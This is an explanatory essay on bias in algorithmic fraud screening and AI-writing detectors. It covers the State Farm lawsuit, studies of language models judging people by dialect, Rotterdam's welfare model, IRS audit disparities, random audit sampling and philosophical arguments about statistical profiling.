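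The complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* relies on a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners with State Farm policies. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, the suit alleges that Black homeowners had to deal with the insurer more often than white homeowners and submit more paperwork to justify their claims. State Farm responded that the suit does not reflect its values and that it is committed to paying what it owes promptly.

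The survey recorded customers' experiences but not how the software worked. Employees might have asked for the extra paperwork on their own initiative, or the claims might have differed. The suit does point to a possible mechanism. State Farm works with a technology company, Duck Creek Technologies, whose partner FRISS uses AI to give claims a fraud score. That connection alone doesn't show which features affected State Farm's decisions, or how.

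In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but let the central one proceed under disparate impact doctrine, which covers neutral practices with unequal effects. She found that the homeowners had plausibly linked State Farm's policy to the "statistical racial disparities", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible.

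In February 2024 the court hearing the homeowners' case against State Farm limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the algorithmic tools that the insurer uses to pick out complex or potentially fraudulent claims. In January 2025 it granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the disclosure the homeowners wanted. Evidence-gathering was still under way in February 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, and no court had ruled on whether State Farm discriminated.

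### Software that accuses writers of using AI

Universities and journals that restrict AI writing may run submissions through a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Many detectors use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word. For a text of *N* words, it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*th word. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text has low perplexity. But people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use simpler sentences, which also lowers perplexity.

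In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese writers for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly classified an average of about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but only about 5% of the American ones. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the detectors' error rate on them fell to about 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the error rate on those rose to about 57%. An honest second-language writer could therefore reduce the risk of being accused by using AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the study as a chapter.

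Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the result. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. In the original study, that figure covers every essay flagged by at least one of the seven detectors.

The study was small, and the detectors it tested are now old. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is a company's account of its own product, but short texts plausibly give a detector too little information.

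Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test in *Style as a Confound*. They used 135,389 texts that non-native writers had sent to an academic editing service between 2018 and 2025, each paired with the version a native-speaking editor returned. They measured false positive rates on the texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widespread, so any verdict of AI writing was almost certainly wrong. They tested 13 public detectors at their standard settings, and the table gives results for seven.

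| Detector | Original texts wrongly flagged | Edited texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags nearly everything is useless but not necessarily biased, since it would presumably flag native speakers too. A flag rate near zero doesn't make a detector good either, because one that never flags anything would also score zero. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it doesn't show whether the gap that Liang and colleagues found has closed.

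The comparison isolates the effect of style because each pair of texts has the same author and content. Editing more than halved MAGE's false positives but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by about a quarter. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors. A researcher who pays for an editor may therefore be less likely to be flagged at one university but more likely at another, depending on which detector each uses. One author works for the editing company, which has a commercial interest in the question. The test also left out commercial detectors such as Turnitin's.

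Writers also have difficulty contesting the result, because a detector gives only a verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI, which would mean that misclassification affects native speakers too.

### Email addresses and paper mills

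Journals also screen for papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. Some warning signs, such as duplicated images, are in the manuscript, but others describe the authors. Sabel and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Publications in Biomedical Science*, tested a simple rule based on whether authors used a private email address and listed a hospital affiliation. It caught nearly nine in ten known fakes but also flagged up to 44% of genuine papers. If one submission in ten were fake and 44% of genuine papers were flagged, more than four in five flags would be wrong.

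A private email address makes it easier to invent an author. Researchers also commonly use one when their institution has no reliable email system, which happens more often in poorer countries, so the feature can act as a proxy for national origin. A journal could instead ask a flagged author for raw data or proof of identity, which would at least give an honest author a way to clear the paper. Publishers seldom reveal how much weight their screening tools give to an email domain or a country, so outsiders cannot estimate how many honest authors these tools delay.

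### Language models that judge by name or dialect

Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning the speaker's race. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable, but the prejudice against the dialect remained.

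The models were versions of GPT-4 and older systems, and no court decides cases this way. But the 2025 study of German dialects mentioned earlier also found bias against dialect speakers in models. Telling a model that the writer spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect, whereas earlier work on race found the opposite. An operator therefore cannot assume that either stating or hiding a person's background is safer.

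In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 model on 70 kinds of decision. The model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Adding instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced these differences.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to choose job applicants for interview. When they added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, and instructions against bias no longer solved the problem. The researchers then altered the models' internal representations of race and sex during use,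 which typically reduced the difference to below 1%. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as an online service usually do not give.

A model that favors minority applicants in hiring may still be unsafe for fraud screening, because it may respond to a name quite differently when judging who looks suspicious than when judging who deserves an opportunity. The mortgage test in *MortarBench* is closer to fraud screening, but the task was to identify deposits that might be foreign rather than fraudulent.

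None of these experiments measured how often a language model wrongly flags honest claims or payments because of a name or dialect. Researchers could take claims that investigators have confirmed as honest, change only the name or writing style, and count the additional flags, each of which would be a false positive caused by the change.

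## Telling real prediction from past suspicion

An experiment like that requires knowing which claims were honest, and an agency normally establishes this only for claims it has investigated. The other claims have no label, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A model trained on such records learns what past investigators found, which depends on where they looked as well as where the abuse was. A feature can therefore predict the label without predicting abuse.

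### Two districts with the same abuse rate

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, 5% of whom are abusive. Officials audit 40% of claimants in the first district and 10% in the second, perhaps because an old scandal damaged the first district's reputation. They choose claimants at random within each district, and the audits are always accurate.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
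| Abusive claimants | 500 | 500 |
| Audits | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusers on record | 200 | 50 |
| Abusers on record per 100 claimants | 2 | 0.5 |
| Abusers on record per 100 audits | 5 | 5 |

If the developers treat everyone without a finding as honest, the model learns to rate claimants in the first district as four times as likely to be abusive. Testing the model on held-back records from the same files would seem to confirm these ratings, because those records contain the same false difference.

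Counting abusers per audit removes the false difference between the districts. So does dividing each district's findings by the chance of an audit there, since 200 ÷ 0.4 and 50 ÷ 0.1 both equal 500. But these corrections work only because officials chose whom to audit at random within each district. Real agencies follow tips, hunches and earlier scores, so nobody knows how likely a given claimant was to be audited. If good tips guided the audits in the first district, 10% of them might find abuse, and a model trained only on audited cases would wrongly learn that abuse is twice as common there. Conversely, if officials audit one group on weak evidence and everyone else only on strong evidence, a smaller share of the group's audits will find abuse, and the model may rate its members as unusually safe.

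Suppose the agency uses the model to allocate next year's 5,000 audits, and the abuse rate stays the same. If it divides them in proportion to recorded abuse, the first district gets 4,000 again and the second 1,000. The agency again finds 200 and 50 abusers, so the fourfold difference persists. If it instead audits only the claimants with the highest scores, all 5,000 audits go to the first district, where it finds 250 abusers. The records for both years then show 450 abusers in the first district and 50 in the second, and the next version of the model learns a ninefold difference. This is a feedback loop, in which the model's flags determine who is audited and the audits produce data that seem to justify the flags.

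### When the label itself is wrong

An agency that audited everyone could still train its model on bad labels. Many agencies record honest mistakes as fraud, so a group that makes more mistakes, perhaps because the forms are in its second language, looks more dishonest. In the Dutch childcare affair, for example, the tax authority developed its model by comparing past correct and incorrect applications, and treated resemblance to the incorrect ones as a sign of possible fraud, according to Amnesty International.

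Investigators also judge similar evidence differently. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in Rotterdam during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. One investigator may take a second toothbrush as proof of a hidden partner, while another may consider it insignificant. If investigators are more willing to draw the harsher conclusion in some neighbourhoods, the model learns to rate those neighbourhoods as riskier.

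Sometimes a label records only that someone didn't respond. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, judges its audit selection partly by how few audits leave the tax due unchanged. When a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters, the IRS generally disallows the claim and counts the audit as one that changed the tax due. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, points out that this makes non-response look like confirmed rule-breaking. IRS officials told GAO that their own research had found Black taxpayers less likely to respond. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may keep choosing the kinds of returns whose filers don't answer letters. GAO recommended leaving non-response cases out of the measure, and the IRS agreed.

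### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam's training data had several of these faults. The city used records of people it had already investigated, some chosen at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in themed sweeps, which could cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It also added the cases the model had selected, and retrained the model every year. About half the people in the training data had a recorded breach, more than twice the share in the city's random sample, so the model, like Amsterdam's, learned from an unrepresentative group.

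The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important variable in the model, and being young raised the score. The higher scores for people in their early twenties were therefore based on very few examples, some of which may have come from sweeps aimed at young men.

Besides language, the inputs included neighbourhood, the length of a person's relationships, financial problems, and caseworkers' notes on subjective matters such as physical appearance. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file from the city, along with training data that the city had disclosed by accident. Its journalists compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents. To isolate the effect of a single trait, they also scored two copies of the whole dataset that differed only in that trait, so that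 everyone was a parent in one copy and no one was in the other.

In the real data, parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share. Language had a much larger effect by itself. Giving everyone poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made a flag 2.22 times as likely, while changing everyone from a man to a woman made it 1.25 times as likely. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

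These tests show which traits the model penalised, but not whether the penalties were deserved. The journalists did not get the labels, so they could not check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often or were wrongly flagged more often. They also had to test the model on the unrepresentative training data, and changing one trait at a time can create implausible people, such as someone over 60 with a small child.

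Rotterdam had the labels and the random sample needed to answer the question. The model's code included a check for whether it over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used this check. Other internal tests found bias. The city changed which variables the model used four times but failed to remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021.

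*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have foreseen the bias by comparing its list of indicators with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which has long treated migrant and single mothers with suspicion. That comparison would probably have singled out the language variables, but it would not have shown which of them predicted anything.

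### What the US tax agency chose to predict

The US tax system allows a better test because the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For first name *f*, surname *s* and place *g*, Bayes' rule gives

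P(Black | *f*, *s*, *g*) ∝ P(Black) × P(*f* | Black) × P(*s* | Black) × P(*g* | Black).

The researchers computed the same product for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two products so they add up to one. The method assumes that names and places are unrelated within each group, which is not quite true. But the estimates were reasonably close to the race that about 2.5 million matched taxpayers had reported on North Carolina's voter rolls.

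They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. Weighting each return by the estimated probability that the taxpayer was Black gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. Regressing audits on that probability gave a ratio of 4.7. The North Carolina data indicated that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true ratio is probably between 2.9 and 4.7.

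The gap was widest among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their income and children. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Black claimants were still audited more often when the researchers, in effect, compared them with others who had underpaid by similar amounts. Race was not an input, and the selection was largely automated, so the researchers looked for the cause in what the system was designed to find.

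The researchers used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners had checked returns almost line by line. They simulated selecting the same share of EITC claimants as the IRS did, targeting either all unpaid tax or overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. They also simulated a perfect selector based on the actual result of each audit.

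| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Credit overclaims, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total unpaid tax, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim lead to large credit overclaims, and the random audits found such mistakes on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that unmarried people generally cannot claim a partner's child, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. But the largest sums of unpaid tax came from business owners who hid enough income to appear eligible for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately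 not Black.

Unlike in the two-district example, the difference in credit errors appeared in random audits, so it did not come from past suspicion. But the IRS had chosen to concentrate on credit errors, which are only one kind of underpayment. The prediction model then widened the gap beyond what perfect knowledge of credit errors would produce. The researchers suspect that missing data contributed, since the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details. The IRS keeps its own model confidential, so the researchers' credit model is a stand-in, although it produced a similar gap.

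The IRS had a practical reason for its choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Targeting total unpaid tax would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold, but Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost.

In a letter to Congress, Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, said that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. He promised substantially fewer postal audits focused on refundable credits and said that the agency had changed how its scoring used information about where children live. He also announced two pilots of new selection methods and promised to publish the results. A year later, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) called the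 changes promising but said it was not yet clear whether they would reduce the gap.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, confirms that EITC audits fell sharply. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model. One pilot was testing the Stanford-led study's idea that auditing larger businesses would narrow the gap, but the agency had no results yet and no measurable goal. Managers said they wanted to select taxpayers solely by risk of noncompliance, which leaves open what kind of noncompliance they mean. In March 2026, two Democratic members of Congress complained that staff cuts had depleted the expertise needed to build and oversee the agency's new tools (The Washington Times, 2026).

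### Drawing a random audit sample

An agency can avoid the selective labels problem by auditing a random sample of cases, whatever their scores. It should draw the sample from everyone the system scores, including people it would never flag, and give each case a known chance of selection. It can draw extra cases from a small group and correct for this by weighting. Investigators should treat every case alike, without seeing its score or knowing why it reached them. They should separately record intent, honest error and failure to respond. If they drop people who are hard to reach, the sample is no longer random.

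Such a sample can be a small part of an agency's work. The IRS's random audits made up about 2% of its audits for 2014. But fraudsters adapt and circumstances change, so an agency needs to draw a new sample regularly.

The agency can then compare abuse among people with and without a feature, and check whether the feature still helps once the model has more direct evidence. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, statistically tested the three criteria DUO had used to select students for checks. According to Amnesty International, Algorithm Audit found no statistical support for type of education or age. Distance from the parents' home was predictive, but Algorithm Audit still judged it inappropriate because it was so closely related to migration background. A lack of statistical support can also mean the sample was too small, so an agency should decide in advance how large a difference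 it needs to detect.

The necessary sample size grows quickly as abuse becomes rarer. Suppose abuse is twice as common among people with a feature as among people without it. The table shows roughly how many randomly selected cases an agency needs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the conventional 5% significance level.

| Abuse rate without the feature | Abuse rate with it | Cases needed per group |
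|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

In the middle row, the agency would investigate about 4,600 people and find about 70 abusers. More than 4,500 honest people would be checked even though nothing in their own files had prompted it. That may be acceptable if investigators look only at existing records or ask for one document, but it is hard to justify for home visits. Card fraud is easier to measure because cardholders can report payments they did not make, even if the bank never flagged those payments.

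Random checks also take time that investigators could spend on more promising cases. DUO's profile-based checks found improper use of the grant in 28% to 39% of cases, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% for random checks. For every 100 checks it moved from the profile to random selection, DUO would have found roughly 24 to 35 fewer cases of improper use. These figures describe the profile as a whole, so they do not show that each criterion in it was useful.

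### Can a random sample measure fraud?

Amnesty International, which wants states to ban risk profiling in social security, argues that even a properly drawn random sample does not give a true measure of fraud. Random sampling corrects for where officials looked, but not for how they define and interpret what they find, or for the social conditions that affect both behaviour and records. Fraud also depends on intent, which is hard to establish. Amnesty adds that agencies should assume a correlation is spurious if they have no tested causal explanation for it.

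Even a random sample can show a false difference between groups if investigators misinterpret the evidence. Suppose 5% of people in each of two groups are abusive, and investigators who check a random sample catch all of them. They also wrongly record abuse in 1% of honest cases in the first group and 4% in the second, because they misread the second group's living arrangements. The sample would show abuse rates of about 6% and 9%, although the true rates are equal. A larger sample would only make the agency more confident in the false difference. To detect the error, the agency could ask a second investigator to judge the same evidence without names or addresses.

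A random sample can correctly measure a difference between groups that comes from social conditions, such as when one group makes more mistakes because its members find the forms hard to understand. The agency would still be wrong to call those mistakes fraud, and might do better to rewrite the forms.

Amnesty's demand for a causal explanation seems too strong. A correlation that recurs in new random samples is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it can help an agency decide where to look even if nobody knows its cause. Knowing the cause helps the agency judge whether the pattern will last and whether it could deal with the problem in another way. Algorithm Audit replied to Amnesty that its own standard also requires a clear and substantive relationship between a criterion and the risk. Amnesty fairly objects that the standard does not define such a relationship.

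Amnesty accepts random selection as a replacement for profiling. By DUO's figures, about 96 of every 100 students checked at random would have been honest, compared with 61 to 72 under the profile. Random selection would have spread the burden evenly across all groups, but DUO would have had to check many more honest students for each case of misuse it found.

Despite its limits, a random sample can give an agency good reason to reject a feature. If a large enough sample shows no relationship between vocational education and misuse of the grant, DUO has no predictive case for using it. Finding a relationship is less conclusive. Students who live near their parents may misuse the grant more often, or inspectors may be quicker to disbelieve them. To tell which, the agency has to examine how the inspectors reached their findings.

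## Is it wrong to use a true statistical pattern against a person?

Suppose DUO had checked its inspectors' work, found no bias, and confirmed that students who live near their parents misuse the grant more often. Most of the students who fit this pattern would still be honest. Philosophers have long argued about whether officials may use a true pattern against honest people who fit it, mostly when discussing American police stops.

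Mogensen's *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* uses Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's term "unalloyed" for racial profiling in which the statistics are accurate, the officials are unprejudiced, their methods are otherwise acceptable, the law they enforce is justified, and the profiling reduces crime. Few real systems meet all these conditions, but assuming they hold helps separate objections to profiling itself from objections to bad data and rough treatment.

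### Everyone generalises

Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) is the best-known defence of generalising. Schauer argues that all evidence depends on generalisations. For example, an official who accepts a payslip as proof of income relies on the fact that most payslips are genuine. So the fact that a feature relies on a generalisation is not enough reason to exclude it.

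People also accept many generalisations based on traits that nobody chose. Insurers charge young men more because young men have more accidents, and states deny the vote to all children, including those who would vote sensibly. According to *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that statistical discrimination is not objectionable in itself, and that failing to treat someone as an individual is not automatically wrong.

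The comparison with age is limited because young drivers who pay a surcharge later benefit from the lower rate, while a person's birthplace never changes. Schauer's argument is sound, but it only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a feature. It applies equally whether the result is a one-day delay or a ruinous debt, so it doesn't settle what an agency may do with the evidence.

### How much harm does profiling add?

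In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Risse and Zeckhauser argue that racial profiling can be justified, assuming that membership of some racial groups correlates with certain crimes and that stopping members of those groups more often prevents more crime than other measures would at the same cost. They accept that profiling comes with resentment, hurt and lost trust, but they attribute most of this to existing racism in society.

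They call a harm "expressive" if it occurs mainly because of the harm that other practices do. In one of their examples, a badly run department store takes 45 minutes to process a credit application. A white customer probably sees incompetence, but a Black customer may conclude that the store delayed her because of her race, and the wait is more painful for her because of racism elsewhere.

Risse and Zeckhauser think that people would hardly resent profiling in a society without racism, and that resentment would hardly fall if a society like ours banned profiling but changed nothing else. They conclude that an official weighing the costs should count only the harm that profiling adds, which they believe is modest. They admit that they cannot prove this, and they doubt that the benefits would justify profiling in drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike.

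Annabelle Lever disagrees about the facts, arguing in *Exchange* (2007) that profiling probably worsens existing racial injustice and would probably cause injustice even in a society that started out fair.

Counting only added harm can also understate the harm when many organisations do the same thing. Suppose ten agencies screen by the same trait, and people feel fully stigmatised if at least two of them do. No agency could reduce the stigma by stopping alone, so each could truthfully say that it adds no harm, even though together they cause all of it. Risse and Zeckhauser suggest that the harms of different forms of racism may overlap in this way. They deny that their argument would excuse every racist practice, since profiling, unlike most, does something useful. But a useful practice can still do more harm than this method counts.

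Lippert-Rasmussen's objection concerns who is entitled to make the argument. According to Mogensen, he suggested that profiling of Black Americans fails a test devised by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, which a justification passes only if anyone in the society could decently offer it to anyone else. A kidnapper can correctly say that children should be with their parents and that paying the ransom will bring the child home. But he cannot decently offer this as a justification, because he is the one keeping the child away. Members of a majority are in a similar position if they tell a minority to accept more searches because it offends more, while sustaining the disadvantages that lead to the offending. A government that publishes its benefit forms only in difficult Dutch likewise has little standing to treat migrants' mistakes as grounds for suspicion.

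Even if Risse and Zeckhauser are right about policing, their argument applies poorly to fraud screening. They also require the unequal burden to be fair, and offer two ways to meet this condition when the affected group objects. The group may benefit overall, as they think Black Americans might from less crime in their own neighbourhoods, or the authorities may compensate everyone they search but do not arrest. When a benefit office catches a fraudulent claim, the money goes back to the treasury, so honest foreign claimants gain no more than anyone else. Identity theft is an exception because extra checks can protect the people whose names the thieves use.

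Compensation is more practical in fraud screening than in street searches, since the agency already has the person's bank details. Risse and Zeckhauser compare it to an airline paying every delayed passenger $100, which is fair on average even if some passengers lose more. A fixed payment for each wrongful flag would also give the agency a reason to care about its error rate. But it would not remove the insult of being wrongly flagged, and the payment might itself insult some people.

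They also limit their argument by distinguishing police from most other institutions. Police often have to decide quickly whom to stop while knowing very little about anyone, but most other institutions can use much more information about the individual. A benefit office, for example, may have years of records. The argument is strongest when the check is brief and people can expect it, as at an airport, and the institution has no better information to use.

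### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She cannot see its colour, but six of every ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is therefore 0.6, which exceeds the 0.5 threshold that civil courts normally apply. Yet most people would be uneasy about making the company pay.

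The unease remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third. One fires 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills the victim. Convicting the first man of murder still seems wrong, even though the probability that he fired the fatal pellet is 0.95. Psychologists have found that ordinary people share this reluctance to rely on statistics alone, as Ross notes in a survey of attempts to explain it.

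Thomson thinks the evidence lacks a causal connection to the event. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help to explain the crash. But the crash and the company's share of the town's taxis do not explain each other, so a court that relied on the share could reach the right verdict only by luck.

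She has an answer to Schauer's point that all evidence is statistical. We may use statistics to judge how far to trust a witness, but the witness's report still has a causal connection to the taxi. Some statistics are also causally connected to what they are used to prove. If an employer's workforce is much whiter than the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular Black applicant.

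Thomson's principle explains a common intuition better than it describes the law, because courts do not follow it consistently. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts accept statistical evidence when people sue over exposure to harmful substances.

In fraud screening, evidence that fraud would leave behind differs from evidence about who tends to commit it. A wrong tax number on a payslip could be there because someone forged the payslip. An applicant's postcode is more like Red Cab's share of the taxis. The agency can use it to estimate how common abuse is among similar applicants, but abuse did not cause the applicant to live there.

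But Thomson's argument is about verdicts, and she holds that people need more assurance when a mistake would do more harm. Having put cold chicken in the fridge that morning is enough reason to say it is there, unless another person would suffer terribly if it were gone. An agency can therefore ask for a bank statement on much weaker evidence than it would need to demand repayment.

Thomson's objection largely disappears for checks that stay short. But if an agency disallows claims when people don't answer its letters, as the IRS generally does, a weak statistical reason for sending one can lead to a debt. Her argument also doesn't explain why ethnicity deserves special concern. By her reasoning, it would be equally wrong to refuse a claim because people with the applicant's shoe size often cheat.

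In *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, Williams argues that even screening requires a causal link. He imagines a society where platinum blondes more often have a serious sexually transmitted disease, although nothing about being blonde causes it, and says doctors would not be justified in profiling them. That seems doubtful if the test is quick and the disease treatable, since the blondes who have it would benefit from testing. But an agency runs a fraud check for its own purposes, so it has less excuse for relying on an unexplained correlation.

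### Choice and responsibility

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they have wills of their own and partly shape their own lives. On his account, treating someone as an individual means respecting this autonomy by giving reasonable weight to the choices they have made in shaping their life, when evidence of those choices is relevant and reasonably available.

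Eidelson does not think this rules out statistics, or even inferences from race. An official who respects people as individuals considers more information about them. He also applies the principle to features other than race. If a licensing body rejects an applicant for an old criminal record and ignores obvious evidence of rehabilitation, it fails to take seriously what the applicant has made of their life since.

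By this standard, Denmark's Model Abroad might be acceptable if its operator gives more weight to a pensioner's home and activities in Denmark than to citizenship, as it says it does. It would not be acceptable to send every foreign pensioner to an investigator without considering their circumstances. A short check is often compatible with respecting the applicant because it lets them supply the missing information. But when ING repeatedly asked a customer about her husband, it ignored information she had already given.

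Eidelson's standard is harder to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs, such as Rotterdam's. That model relied most on age, which nobody chooses. An operator cannot show that it respects people's choices just by using many inputs.

Mogensen puts more emphasis on responsibility. He proposes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to treat someone worse because of a judgement about what they deserve if they are responsible neither for the trait the judgement rests on nor for others using that trait in this way. A Black driver whom police stop because of crime statistics meets both conditions.

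The second condition explains why police may use a victim's description of a mugger as South Asian. If the man they detain is the mugger, he is responsible for their looking for someone South Asian. But a member of a group with a high crime rate did not create that rate.

Mogensen's principle covers nationality and, for people who cannot afford to move, arguably postcode. It also covers charging young men more for insurance, at least if the insurer judges them to be careless. He therefore accepts that the wrong is minor in itself and that other reasons can easily outweigh it. It becomes serious when it is part of a pattern of similar acts that together produce a very bad result. He uses the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage. Someone who looked at one wire at a time would not understand why the bird doesn't fly around it.

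This also answers the claim by each of the ten agencies that it does no harm. A one-day delay is a small burden, but the same person may face one at the benefit office, another at the bank and a third when a relative applies for a visa, and each operator sees only the delay it causes. So Mogensen's argument can apply to short checks, but mainly when they repeatedly fall on people whom other institutions also treat with suspicion.

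The burden on people is also central to *Differences That Make a Difference*, which treats statistical profiling as a universal part of human thinking. On this account, profiling is not wrong in itself but becomes wrong when that burden is unreasonable.

### What a flag says, and what it makes worse

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination can be wrong because it demeans people. According to Mogensen, she thinks that racial profiling in the United States conveys more than a statistic because it evokes the stereotype that Black people are naturally disposed to crime. Profiling a group that isn't subject to such a stereotype may not convey a similar message. Risse and Zeckhauser observe that white people did not object to the extra attention they received during the 2002 search for the Washington-area sniper, when the authorities wrongly assumed that the killer was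 white.

Hosein (2018) makes a similar distinction, arguing that profiling African Americans and Muslims is impermissible even if it reduces crime, whereas profiling white men may be permissible, because the groups differ in history and social position. This would rule out only some proxies. A tax office could still check yacht owners more closely, for example, because doing so insults nobody.

Secret profiling is a difficulty for this argument, since a policy nobody knows about seems to send no message. Mogensen reports that Eidelson accepts that there might be no substantial moral objection to secret profiling if it were entirely harmless, but does not believe anyone has a persuasive case for it in the real world.

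Fraud screeners want secrecy, so the difficulty is practical as well as theoretical. But the features used by the Dutch tax authority and DUO became public, and ING's customers could guess why the bank had stopped their payments. An agency would be wise to consider what its use of a feature would express if the public learned of it.

Making the check shorter does little to remove the insult. ING's customer could answer a question about his brother's name in a minute, but the question still suggested that an Arabic-sounding name was suspicious. Checking people from every group at least occasionally might help because, as Risse and Zeckhauser note, it shows that the authorities are not doing anything to one group that they would not do to others.

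Eidelson adds that some acts are disrespectful only because of social convention, and that changing what such an act means may be better than abandoning it. A government might do this over time by explaining a check and applying it widely, but a single bank cannot change how people interpret its questions about an Arabic-sounding name.

Hellman (2023) also argues, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, that if an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason not to do it. This argument does not depend on anyone noticing the message. Better data will help when the earlier injustice has made the data inaccurate, but not when the data correctly record a disadvantage that the injustice caused.

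Her loan example, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, is of the second kind. Employers pay a woman less because she is a woman, and a bank then refuses her a loan because her income is low. The bank has her income right, but refusing the loan adds to the harm. Similarly, if discrimination leaves a group with irregular work, a benefit office that treats the resulting reporting mistakes as signs of dishonesty makes the original disadvantage worse.

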